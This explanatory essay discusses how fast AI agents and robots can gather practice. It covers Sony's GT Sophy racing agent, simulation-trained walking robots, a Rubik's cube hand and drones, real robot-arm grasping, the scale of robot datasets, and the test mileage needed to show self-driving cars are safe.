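Sony AI began the project in April 2020 and spent most of the first nine months building the system that ran the consoles. Large-scale training began in January 2021. The final agent practised for 7 to 12 days, about 2% of the year and a half that led to the October victory. Practice took up more of the project than this, because the developers also trained the many versions they rejected. Even so, most of the calendar time went into finding out what the agent should practise and how to reward it.

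Some of this work depended on human testers, who could not be copied. GT Sophy could not prepare for human drivers by racing only against itself. People sometimes brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent used to its own braking would run into the back of them. The developers added older agents and the game's slower built-in drivers as training opponents, then had human testers race against the best candidates. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) describes agents that moved aside when a human car lunged at them from a safe distance, a fault that had not shown up in races between programs. A week before the July event, similar tests revealed agents that crashed into opponents and blocked them aggressively. The team changed the rewards, then trained and tested new agents within that week, as Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026) recounts.

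Later research has found ways to shorten parts of this process. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) presents a system in which AI models write the reward function from a description in ordinary language, and it produced superhuman agents more consistently than earlier work. This could save the developers much of the tuning, although an agent still has to practise in real time before anyone knows whether a new reward works. Sony AI also describes a method for changing the behaviour of a finished agent in as few as 100 laps, where an older method needed 80,000. At two minutes a lap, that is about 3 hours of driving instead of nearly 2,700.

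### Why a console is easier than a car

A real racing car also runs at a speed factor of 1, but GT Sophy had several advantages that its developers could not have given a real car.

The game's most useful feature for training was probably the instant reset. In a race, a driver may get only a few chances, or none, to pass another car by first driving in its slipstream, where there is less air resistance. Sony AI could place GT Sophy behind an opponent on a long straight again and again, with small variations. If the agent lost control of a car during a test, the system saved the situation just before the mistake and used it as the start of further practice. These resets gave the agent many more useful attempts per hour, even though the game ran only in real time. On a real track, someone would have to bring both cars back and get them up to speed each time.

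The cars in the game also needed no repairs. Fuchs and colleagues' agent drove an average of 946,453 kilometres before it beat the best human lap. Real cars would have stopped for fuel, tyres and maintenance, lowering the duty cycle, and their handling would have changed as they wore. When the researchers reduced the tyres' grip in the simulator without retraining the agent, it took the three sharpest curves too aggressively and hit the outer edge of the track.

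Practising in a game also put nobody in danger. GT Sophy's training began with 20 cars per console taking random actions, and an early version of Fuchs and colleagues' agent scraped along the walls in sharp bends instead of braking. A real car could not safely practise like that at racing speed, and any crash might have ended its training.

Finally, the game gave GT Sophy the exact position and speed of every nearby car. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025) points out that such information is hard to get in the real world. The paper's agent races at champion level using only camera views and onboard motion sensors, but its critic still had the simulator's exact data during training.

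## Walking robots, robot hands and drones trained in simulation

A real robot can practise only at normal speed and can break when it falls, so engineers often train it mostly in a simulator. Unlike the simulators for Go and Dota 2, a simulator of the physical world is only approximate, so a skill learned there can fail on the real robot.

### From the simulator to the robot

Sim-to-real transfer usually goes something like this:

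1. Engineers build a simulated robot with the real one's shape, weight and motors. A physics engine, a program that calculates forces and collisions, works out how the robot moves after each command.
2. Thousands of simulated robots practise at once on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many similar calculations in parallel. One neural network controls them all and learns from their combined experience.
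3. The simulator varies the physics at random. One robot may walk on a slippery floor, another may be too heavy, and a third may have motors that respond late. Engineers call this domain randomisation.
4. Engineers run the network on the real robot, record where its movements differ from the simulator's predictions, correct the simulator and train again.

Randomly varying friction, mass and delay in the simulator helps because nobody can measure them exactly, and all three can change as a robot wears or carries a load. A network that copes with a wide range of values will probably cope with the real ones if they fall within that range. It may still fail if the simulator leaves out an important effect, and engineers need real data to find such effects.

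Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that engineers repeat the cycle of training, testing and correction until the network is reliable. The cycles happen one after another, and a faster simulator shortens the training in each cycle but not the test on the physical robot.

### Thirty-four days of walking in 20 minutes

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. They simulated 4,096 robots on one GPU and updated the network 1,500 times. Before each update, every robot acted for 24 steps of a fiftieth of a second, so its total practice was

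24 × 1,500 / 50 = 720 seconds

or 12 minutes. Together the robots practised for 819 hours, about 34 days. Training took just under 20 minutes, so each robot ran at a speed factor of about 0.6, slower than real time. All of them together gathered experience about 2,460 times as fast as one real robot could. As with Dota 2, the gain came entirely from running many copies.

Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, then fell more slowly. Using too many robots also made the network worse. With a fixed amount of practice per update, adding robots shortens the stretch of movement from each one, and the algorithm learned poorly when stretches were shorter than about half a second.

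The robots started on easy ground, and any robot that crossed its patch moved on to a harder one. The simulator varied the ground's friction, added sensor noise based on measurements of the real robot, and pushed each robot every ten seconds. In simulation, robots controlled by the trained network climbed 20-centimetre stairs nearly every time.

The real ANYmal also walked up and down stairs, but errors in the ground map it built from laser scans made it less reliable. Rudin and colleagues therefore limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second. They report no success rate for the real robot, and they aimed for fast training rather than the most robust walker. Earlier learned controllers for similar robots had taken 12 to 120 hours to train.

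Robots can now learn to walk on two legs almost as quickly as on four. Seo and colleagues trained humanoid robots to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes on one GPU, while varying mass, friction and delay and pushing the robots. Their method reuses old experience, as GT Sophy's did, which helps when the simulator generates experience more slowly than the robot can learn from it.

### Thirteen thousand years with a Rubik's Cube

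Handling an object took far more practice. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the neural network controlled only the fingers.

The network gathered about 13,000 years of experience over several months, using 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. If that took six months, it gathered experience about 26,000 times as fast as one real hand could. As with OpenAI Five, the engineers kept changing the simulator and the network during training.

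OpenAI also automated the random variation. Training began with one simulated hand, based on measurements of the real one. Whenever the network did well enough, the program widened the range of some property. By the end, the cube weighed from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of its normal strength. The network had a memory, which let it adjust to the cube in the hand. In simulated tests, it took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and about 4 seconds after some practice.

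OpenAI had the real hand scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. The best network completed half of a difficult scramble in six out of ten trials and the whole scramble in two. In those trials, sensors inside the cube reported how far each face had turned. When the system used cameras for this instead, it completed half the scramble in two trials and never completed all of it.

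Without random variation in the simulation, the hand would probably have failed. OpenAI trained a second network to judge the cube's position from camera images. When trained on simulated images without random variation, this network misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With variation, the average errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

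A transferred skill can also get much worse when the hardware changes. An earlier OpenAI network turned a plain block to the requested position an average of 18.8 times in a row. After the researchers modified the robot hand, the same network averaged 4.0. Each average comes from only ten trials, but the drop is large.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues used real data to correct the simulator instead of varying its physics at random. Their drone, Swift, raced three human champions through a course of seven gates. It won 15 of 25 races, including most of those against each pilot, and its fastest time was half a second better than the best human time.

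Swift's network first trained for 100 million steps with 100 simulated drones, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The real drone estimated its position 100 times a second. If each simulated step also covered a hundredth of a second, the drones flew for a combined total of about 280 hours, each at about 3.3 times real time.

The researchers then had this network fly the real drone around the track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while an external camera system measured its exact position. They compared the recordings with the simulation and modelled two kinds of error:

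- **Sensing.** At high speed, the drone's own camera images blurred and its position estimates drifted. A statistical model learned what this drift looked like and generated similar drift in the simulator.
- **Movement.** The real drone accelerated slightly differently from the simulated one. For each simulated moment, the program looked up the five most similar recorded moments and applied the average difference.

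The network trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator, which would take about ten minutes at the same rate. One round of correction was enough, since lap times changed by only about 0.02 seconds when the researchers recorded new flights and repeated the process.

In simulated tests with realistic sensing errors or air resistance, a network trained with random variation alone could not finish a lap. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge, because this network had no access to the real data. But it makes sense that drone racing needs a more exact simulator than walking does, because a racing drone has to fly close to its physical limits, while a walking robot can leave itself a margin for error.

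Swift relied on more real data than the 50 seconds. Forces from the air are hard to calculate from basic physics, so the researchers had already fitted that part of the simulator to measurements from real flights on the same track. They also used logs from the real drone to model its motor controller and battery.

Swift had some advantages over the pilots, including a reaction time of 40 milliseconds against their average of 220. The pilots' cameras refreshed four times as fast as Swift's. The pilots could also carry on after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do, and they coped better with changes in lighting.

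### Humanoid robots

The best-documented recent result for humanoids is SONIC (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a controller from the chip maker NVIDIA that makes a robot copy human movements. It trained for seven days on 128 GPUs, with 700 hours of recorded human motion as examples. A real robot using it completed 123 of 124 test movements, and the simulated robot completed all of them. Training on more GPUs gave a better controller after the same number of updates, so the extra simulated copies of the robot improved the controller's skill more than they shortened training.

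The recordings are experience from the physical world, although they come from people rather than robots. They also make the task easier, because SONIC only has to follow a given movement rather than decide what to do.

| Skill | Simulated experience | Training time | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a Rubik's Cube (2019) | about 13,000 years | several months | whole scramble in 2 of 10 trials, half in 6 |
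| Walking on four legs (2021) | 34 days | under 20 minutes | climbed stairs, no success rate reported |
| Drone racing (2023) | about 12 days, at 100 steps a second | about an hour | won 15 of 25 races |
| Copying human movements (2025) | 21,000 GPU-hours of training | 7 days | 123 of 124 movements |

The hand practised about 140,000 times as much as the four-legged robot and still failed most of its full scrambles. Learning algorithms improved between 2019 and 2021, so the difficulty of the task does not explain the whole difference. But some physical skills need far more experience than others, and a fast simulator alone does not guarantee that a robot will perform a skill reliably.

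Newer humanoids have learned to play sports. The robot in *Humanoid Badminton* (2026) learned in simulation and returned 89.4% of shots in 20 rallies with people, while external cameras tracked the shuttlecock. The company Skild AI claims that its robots learned football through more than 140 years of simulated self-play, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). They had first practised drills based on human movement.

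Sporting records are weaker evidence about learning, because they also depend on the robot's hardware. In August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (Live Science, 2026) quotes a robotics researcher who attributes that year's robot records mostly to mechanical design.

### Soft objects, liquids, fine contact and people

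Six numbers are enough to describe the position and orientation of a rigid object, such as a section of a robot's leg. A towel can bend anywhere, so a simulator has to track many points on it and the forces between them. Liquids can also split, merge and splash. Adding detail makes the simulator more accurate but slower. Engineers also have to measure properties such as how far the cloth stretches or how thick the liquid is, and these can differ from one towel or sauce to the next.

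Even rigid objects are difficult to simulate when they touch in complicated ways. Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI modelled the Rubik's Cube as 26 blocks with 66 possible directions of movement between them, but say they could not capture the real cube accurately. The simulated cube was too hard to turn when its blocks had perfectly sharp edges, so they shaved about 1.4 millimetres off every edge.

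Contact also takes a lot of computing. Rudin and colleagues sped up their simulator by checking for collisions only at certain parts of the robot's body. The simulator still ran at about half its final speed at the start of training, when the robots were crowded together and fell often. With SONIC, the real robot's upper body followed the recorded movements almost as closely as the simulated one's, but its feet were off by an average of 54 millimetres, compared with 29 in simulation. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of placing feet precisely on real ground.

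People are even harder to simulate, because no equation describes what they will do. Swift's developers avoided the problem by giving it no information about its opponent, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. The badminton robot played with people, but a shuttlecock follows the same physics whoever hits it. A robot that helps someone out of bed would have to predict how the person will move and react, and developers who simulate driving face a similar problem with other road users.

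### Practising in a learned world model

Researchers can train a neural network, called a world model, to predict physical behaviour instead of writing out the physics of, say, a folding towel. The model learns from recordings of a robot at work. Given the current camera images and a planned action, it predicts the images that will follow. Many copies of the robot's controller can then practise in these predictions at once. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes several systems that use such practice to replace much of a robot's physical trial and error.

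Some world models are accurate enough to predict which controllers will work. *WoVR+* (2026) compares two controllers on three tasks, running each controller 120 times per task on a real robot and 120 times in the world model. The real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.97, although this rests on only six pairs of numbers, and each simulated attempt began from the first images of a real one. If this holds more widely, developers could shorten each round of development by rejecting bad controllers without testing them on a robot.

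Practising in a world model can also improve a controller. *Physical Canvas* (2026) uses a world model that predicts touch as well as images. After practice in the best version of that model, one controller's average success on four real tasks rose from 59.1% to 70.8%. A weaker controller improved from 11.2% to 19.1%, but it still never succeeded with a test tube or a Rubik's Cube. Its low starting success was probably part of the reason, since the stronger controller did benefit from the world model on the cube task. A controller that almost never succeeds gets little useful feedback from practice, even in a perfect simulator.

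One objection is that a model learned from data cannot reveal what the data omit. If no recording shows a wet glass slipping from a gripper, the model may predict that wet glasses behave like dry ones. Practice can make such a mistake worse, because the controller is rewarded inside the model and may learn to rely on movements that work only there. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) makes the related point that the benefits of a learned simulator depend on whether it correctly reproduces the effects of the robot's actions.

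Practice in a world model can still be useful, because the recordings can teach a controller more than it has already learned from them. A model may also combine lessons from different recordings, for example by applying what it learned about wet plates to a wet glass. But this is a guess until somebody tries it with a real glass.

The results in *WoVR+* suggest that training on attempts generated by a world model helps less when situations are more varied. Adding successful generated attempts to a controller's training raised its success rate from 71% to 91% when the starting positions were fixed, but only from about 73% to 77% when they varied at random, possibly because the same number of recordings had to cover many more situations.

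More recordings would probably help, but they have to be collected in the physical world, for example with real robot arms. A world model can then replay and vary each recorded hour many times. If the model mispredicts how an unfamiliar object behaves, the developers need another round of recording that object, retraining the model and testing the robot, in that order.

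## Robot arms that practise on physical hardware

Simulators poorly reproduce soft material and fine contact, both of which a robot arm has to handle when it picks up a sponge. Arms have therefore learned much of their object handling by practising with real objects, at a speed factor of 1. Engineers can still use more arms and run them for longer each day, as Sony AI did with its consoles. But arms wear out and objects roll out of reach, so someone has to repair the arms and put the objects back.

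### Google's grasping arms

Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, describe how Google used between 6 and 14 arms to make about 800,000 attempts at picking up household and office objects. This took two months and worked roughly like this:

1. An arm moved its gripper into a bin of objects, closed it and lifted. A camera behind the arm recorded an image at each step.
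2. The arm checked the result itself. If its fingers had not closed fully, it was probably holding something. To catch thin objects, it also photographed the bin, dropped whatever it held and photographed the bin again.
3. A neural network trained on the attempts of all the arms. It learned to predict, from an image and a proposed movement, how likely a grasp was to succeed.
4. The arms then used the network to choose their movements, which produced better attempts to train on.

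About half the attempts used random movements, which succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. The researchers updated the network only four times, so nearly all the practice could happen in parallel.

The finished system failed in 20 of 100 attempts with objects it had never seen, while a hand-designed system failed in 35. When it had to empty a bin, and so could not keep picking the easy objects, it failed 17.5% of the time. The failure rate on this test was 47.5% with only the first eighth of the training data, 36.7% with a quarter and 25% with half. Some of this improvement may have come from the quality of the later training attempts, which had more steps and succeeded more often.

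In *Deep Learning for Robots*, Levine (2016) puts the total practice time at about 3,000 robot-hours, or 13.5 seconds per attempt. He notes that a child can grasp objects reliably after a year. A baby awake for ten hours a day has about 3,650 waking hours in that year, but it also learns much besides grasping in that time.

Each of the last two doublings of the data cut failures by about 30%. If that continued, reducing the failure rate from 17.5% to 1% would take eight more doublings, or about 770,000 robot-hours. Fourteen arms working without a pause would need more than six years.

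### Better results from fewer attempts

Google got much of this improvement sooner by changing the algorithm. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained seven arms on 580,000 stored attempts and 28,000 new ones. The arms succeeded in 96% of 714 attempts with unfamiliar objects. The 2016 method, trained on 900,000 attempts, had a 78% success rate in the same test. If each doubling of the data cut failures by 30%, the old method would have needed about 27 times its 900,000 attempts to match the new one.

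The 2016 network judged only whether the next grasp would work. QT-Opt's network, like GT Sophy's critic, predicts future reward. Its estimate for taking action a in situation s is called Q(s, a). Training moves this estimate closer to

r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for the current step, s′ is the situation that follows, V(s′) is the estimated value of the best action there, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The arm earns 1 for lifting an object and loses a little for every step it takes. Because the value of a successful grasp passes back to the steps before it, the network can learn to prepare a grasp.

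In one test, the arm had to break up a toy puzzle before any piece would fit in its gripper. It succeeded in 19 of 24 attempts, against 13 of 24 for the older method. When the researchers pushed a tennis ball out of its grip, it recovered the ball in 28 of 38 attempts, against 4 of 25.

Training on the stored attempts alone gave a success rate of 87%. Adding the last 28,000 attempts, which was 5% more data, removed about two thirds of the remaining failures. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the arms were now testing the network's mistaken predictions, which allowed them to be corrected quickly. An arm can detect within seconds whether it is holding something, so each round of practice can be short. The number of attempts limits the speed of learning here, and the delay between them hardly matters.

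### Why the arms were idle most of the time

Six arms running without pause for two months would log about 8,800 hours, and fourteen would log about 20,500. The 3,000 hours of practice in 2016 were therefore 15% to 34% of what was possible, or 3.5 to 8 hours a day for each arm. The stronger violin students in Berlin practised alone for 3.5 hours a day, so each arm practised at most about twice as long per day.

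The arms seem to have practised for an even smaller share of the time in 2018. Kalashnikov and colleagues report about 800 robot-hours over four months, which is 4% of the 20,500 hours that seven arms had available. But 800 hours in total would allow only 5 seconds per attempt, which seems too little for up to 20 movements and a check of the result. If each arm instead ran for 800 hours, an attempt took 35 seconds and the arms practised for 27% of the time.

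Much of the idle time probably fell between experiments. The 2018 data came from several experiments, and the paper describes the collection as taking several weeks, much less than the four months from start to finish.

The arms could practise without constant supervision. In 2018 staff replaced the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms alone at night and on weekends. During those unattended hours the arms had the same few objects to practise with, so they probably learned less. Small objects could also roll into corners that the gripper couldn't reach. In 2016 the researchers had used bins with sloping sides to prevent this.

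By the end of the 2016 project, the gripper fingers had worn into visibly different shapes. This helped in one way, because the network had to learn to grasp with slightly different grippers, but people also had to maintain the arms.

Grasping is unusually easy to repeat, because the arm only has to drop the object to start again. If a robot is learning to pour sauce, someone has to refill the jug and wipe the table, or the robot has to learn to do that as well.

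### Walking after 20 minutes of practice

A real robot can sometimes learn a skill in minutes rather than months. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a legged robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes without first practising in a simulator. It inched forward after 5 minutes, took large but unsteady steps after 10, and moved more cautiously and kept its balance after 15. The robot gathered data for about 17 of the 20 minutes, a duty cycle of 0.85. Preparing the software took about a minute, and resetting and turning the robot took most of the rest.

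Rudin and colleagues' simulated robots also trained for about 20 minutes, but they accumulated 819 hours of practice, roughly 2,900 times as much as the real robot. The real robot had an easier task, however. It learned to cross one surface at a time, such as solid ground or memory foam, while the simulated robots also learned to handle stairs and obstacles. Still, the real-robot experiment shows that a good algorithm can make up for the lack of a fast simulator when the skill is narrow enough.

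*DayDreamer* (2022) reports on four real robots that learned different tasks from scratch, including one that learned to walk in about an hour. Its algorithm, Dreamer, lets each robot practise in a world model built from the robot's own experience. Dreamer worked with the same settings on all four robots, whereas searching for new settings on each one would have taken many more hours of physical practice.

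Grasping needs more experience than this partly because the arm has to handle unfamiliar objects. Kalashnikov and colleagues trained with about 1,000 different objects. The walking robot also gathered about 20 samples a second, each of which could show whether it was moving forward, while a grasping arm had to finish an attempt to learn whether it had succeeded.

### Hours of demonstrations

A robot that starts with random movements may never fold a shirt, so developers often use demonstrations to start training for long tasks like this. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot by remote control while it records camera images and the motion of every joint. A network then learns to imitate the recorded movements.

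Teleoperation runs in real time and needs a person at the controls. According to a blog post by Peike Li, NVIDIA's Jim Fan objects that each robot has only 24 hours in a day and needs a human for every one of them. Developers have partly avoided this limit by recording people who use hand-held or wearable devices instead of robots.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of robot data in a year for π0, its first general-purpose model, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* The data company Scale AI says it collected more than 100,000 hours in 2025, according to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*.

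The largest claimed collection belongs to Generalist AI, another robotics company. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. The data came from thousands of collection devices and robots in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company's later *GEN-1* had half a million hours to train on. At 10,000 hours a week, the additional 230,000 hours would take 23 weeks to collect.

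| Project | Hours, by the companies' own counts | As years without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, π0 | about 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Scale AI, 2025 | more than 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist AI, GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist AI, GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 |

These totals do not all count the same thing. An hour of data from a robot folding a shirt includes the commands sent to its motors, while an hour from a hand-held device shows how a person moved. The companies also decide which hours are good enough to count.

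Generalist AI says that robotics is no longer limited by data. It found that a model's error in predicting the next movement, L, falls with the amount of training data, D, according to

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D_c and α are constants fitted to the task. Each doubling of the data thus reduces the error by the same proportion. But this suggests that more data would still help, which sits awkwardly with the claim that data no longer limits progress. The best GEN-0 models, which reached success rates of up to 99% in some cases, also needed more than 550 hours of data on the particular tasks they performed. These are the company's own tests.

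Learning from the recordings is far quicker than making them. Generalist AI says its system can process 6.85 years of experience per day of training, so it could go through all 270,000 hours in four and a half days. Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation* finds that the largest models for handling objects are typically trained with about 1% as much computing as frontier AI models in other fields. If developers had much more useful data, they could presumably pay for the computing needed to train on it.

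Robots can also improve through their own practice once demonstrations have given them a reasonable start. The final 28,000 attempts in QT-Opt were an early example, although the start there came from a simple scripted program rather than a human demonstrator. Physical Intelligence has since applied the idea to a general-purpose model, π*0.6, which learns from its own attempts as well as from demonstrations. Because a person doesn't need to steer every movement, robots could practise for much longer each day than a person works.

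Another way to gather data is to film people at work with cameras they wear. *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* describes NVIDIA's EgoScale, which first trained on 20,854 hours of such video, using the movements of people's wrists and hands. It then trained on a small set of matching human and robot recordings, and finally on a few demonstrations of each task. Its success rate was 54% higher than without the video. A person with a camera can work in any kitchen, whereas a teleoperation station costs $40,000 to $60,000 and someone has to install it there.

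### The 100,000-year data gap

All these datasets are small compared with the text that language models learn from. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data. He writes that at that pace, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

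Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, does not expect anyone to wait that long. He argues that developers cannot simply repeat with robots what worked for chatbots. He points out that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but it is very hard to recover exact finger movements from flat images. He does not trust simulation for handling objects either, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

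Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years of reading is reasonable as a rough estimate. *Why we need more compute for inference* puts human reading speed at about 250 words a minute, or roughly 6 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to *The sample efficiency black hole*, frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would take about 57,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens and about 570,000 years to read 100 trillion.

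Reading speed has no obvious connection to how fast a robot takes in information, so a robot may not need 100,000 years of practice. A robot that records ten images a second, each containing one useful token, would need about 57,000 years to collect 18 trillion tokens. With 100 useful tokens per image, it would need about 570 years. Much of the data is repetitive, since consecutive images of a gripper approaching a cup look nearly the same, but nobody knows exactly how much to discount it.

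Robots may also need more or less data than chatbots. Goldberg expects them to need more because physical tasks are more complex. But an eighteen-year-old has been awake for only roughly 100,000 hours, or about 11 years without a pause, and can handle most household objects. *The sample efficiency black hole* adds that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. The 100,000-year figure therefore assumes that robots will learn about as inefficiently as language models.

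If the companies' figures are right, the pace of data collection in Goldberg's argument is out of date. Ten thousand hours a week is about 59 years of data per year, which would reduce the wait from 100,000 years to 1,700. If the pace also doubled every year, the wait would be about 11 years. Such growth is not guaranteed, but dividing the gap by the current pace assumes no growth at all.

### Replies from other roboticists

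Sergey Levine, the first author of the 2016 grasping paper and now at Physical Intelligence, thinks the gap is much smaller. In Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, an investor's account, he compared robot data with the datasets for models that process both text and images, and recalled a gap of 10 to 100 times. Starting from π0's 10,000 hours, that would be 100,000 to 1 million hours, and Generalist AI claims to be within this range already. But the company says GEN-1 does not solve all tasks. Either robots need more data than Levine's comparison implies, or the number of hours is a poor measure of what robots can learn from their data.

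*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates that collecting 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2, would take about 70,000 robot-years. This assumes that a robot gathers 10 useful tokens a second, with a tenfold allowance for idle time and useless data. A thousand robots would need 70 years. They would need 0.7 years if each year of robot data could be supplemented with ten years' worth of simulation, and human video reduced the remaining need tenfold again.

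The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that simulation and video each cut the need for physical practice tenfold, and that these reductions multiply. The post acknowledges that they might not. For example, if the hard part of a task is the contact between gripper and object, simulation and video may both leave it out. The target is also low by current standards. With a target of 18 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives about six years.

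*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describe a debate among leading roboticists over whether data alone is enough. Russ Tedrake argued for data, citing a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As his team added demonstrations of other tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers had previously had to program. Aude Billard replied that real-world data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly, so scaling up data without some underlying structure could produce brittle robots.

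If Billard is right, engineers could reduce how much practice a robot needs by building in what they already know about physics and geometry. A robot that can calculate how to move its hand to a given point doesn't have to learn how from examples. But building in this knowledge would take engineers' time.

### How long a fleet would need

The table shows how long different numbers of robots would need to collect 100,000 years of data from scratch. Eight hours a day, a duty cycle of one third, is close to the best that Google's arms could have achieved in 2016. Twenty hours a day would require robots that mostly work without supervision. The last column uses the upper end of the range based on Levine's comparison.

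| Robots | 100,000 years, at 8 hours a day | 100,000 years, at 20 hours a day | 1 million hours, at 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 years | 120 years | 125 days |
| 10,000 | 30 years | 12 years | 13 days |
| 100,000 | 3 years | 1.2 years | about a day |

The uncertainty about how much data robots need thus matters more than the duty cycle. A thousand robots could take anywhere from less than three months to roughly three centuries to collect that data.

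If people had to steer every robot, reaching the larger target would take about 146,000 full-time operators for three years. This assumes 100,000 robots working eight hours a day, including weekends. Somebody would also have to build the robots first.

The table counts every hour as equally useful, although this would not be true if a thousand arms all folded the same towel. Generalist AI reports that the quality and variety of its data matter more than the volume. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* similarly notes that factories already have more than four million industrial robots, but most repeat the same few movements. It estimates that running 1,000 robots for a year on sufficiently varied tasks would be a billion-dollar project.

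Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough that customers will pay for their work, then training them on the data they collect on the job. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, says its robots gathered 22 years of data over four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one year he gives for the largest dataset, but the robots were doing one narrow job. The company has used this data to help its robots learn to stack packages, a related but quite different task. Goldberg's other example is Waymo, whose robotaxis collect data as they carry passengers.

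## Self-driving cars and the problem of rare events

A robot arm that drops a package can detect the failure within seconds and try again. In driving, the worst failures are deaths, which are rare. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US, or one per 92 million miles or so. An average person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, according to a Waymo figure repeated in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). At that rate, there is roughly one death per 108 lifetimes of driving.

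A fleet of self-driving cars can share this driving and continue through the night. But on public roads the speed factor is always 1, and it can take a long time to find out whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, calculated how long. Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in each mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If cars as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through n miles without a death, a fleet that does so is probably no worse than people. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for n gives

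n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

With F at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. When F is this small, n is almost exactly 3 / F, or three times the average distance between deaths.

A fleet of 100 cars that drives day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers

100 × 25 × 24 × 365 = 21.9 million miles a year

and needs about 12.5 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars covers 6 million miles a day and needs about 46 days. Here a hundred times as many copies really are a hundred times as fast, because a mile counts the same whichever car drives it, as long as all the cars run the same software.

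The result depends on the human death rate, which has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the distance falls to about 224 million miles.

Cars safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. The chance of passing would be 5% for cars exactly as safe as human drivers, 22% for cars twice as safe, and 74% for cars ten times as safe. If one death occurred, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles in total to reach the same confidence.

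The test also puts the public at risk. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, 275 million miles of driving would cause three deaths on average. A regulator might reasonably refuse to allow 10,000 unproven cars on the road, but a much smaller fleet would need years to complete the test. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) concludes that regulators will have to estimate safety in other ways and that widespread deployment will be the true test.

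### Proving a small improvement

Showing that the cars are somewhat better than people takes much longer than showing that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human death rate and λ is the cars' true rate. The two numbers allow a 5% chance of declaring the cars safer when they are not, and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving a small difference roughly quadruples the distance.

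If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths, the distance n is about 11.3 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance and the cars about 99. Chance typically moves the cars' number up or down by about 10, so a difference of 25 is unlikely to be due to chance. Over 275 million miles, the expected numbers would be 3.0 and 2.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

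| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed | 100 cars | 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more deaths than people, with none in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years | 46 days |
| 20% fewer deaths | 11 billion | 518 years | 5.2 years |
| 5% fewer deaths | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years | 98 years |
| 20% fewer reported injuries | 161 million | 7.3 years | 27 days |
| 20% fewer reported crashes | 65 million | 3 years | 11 days |

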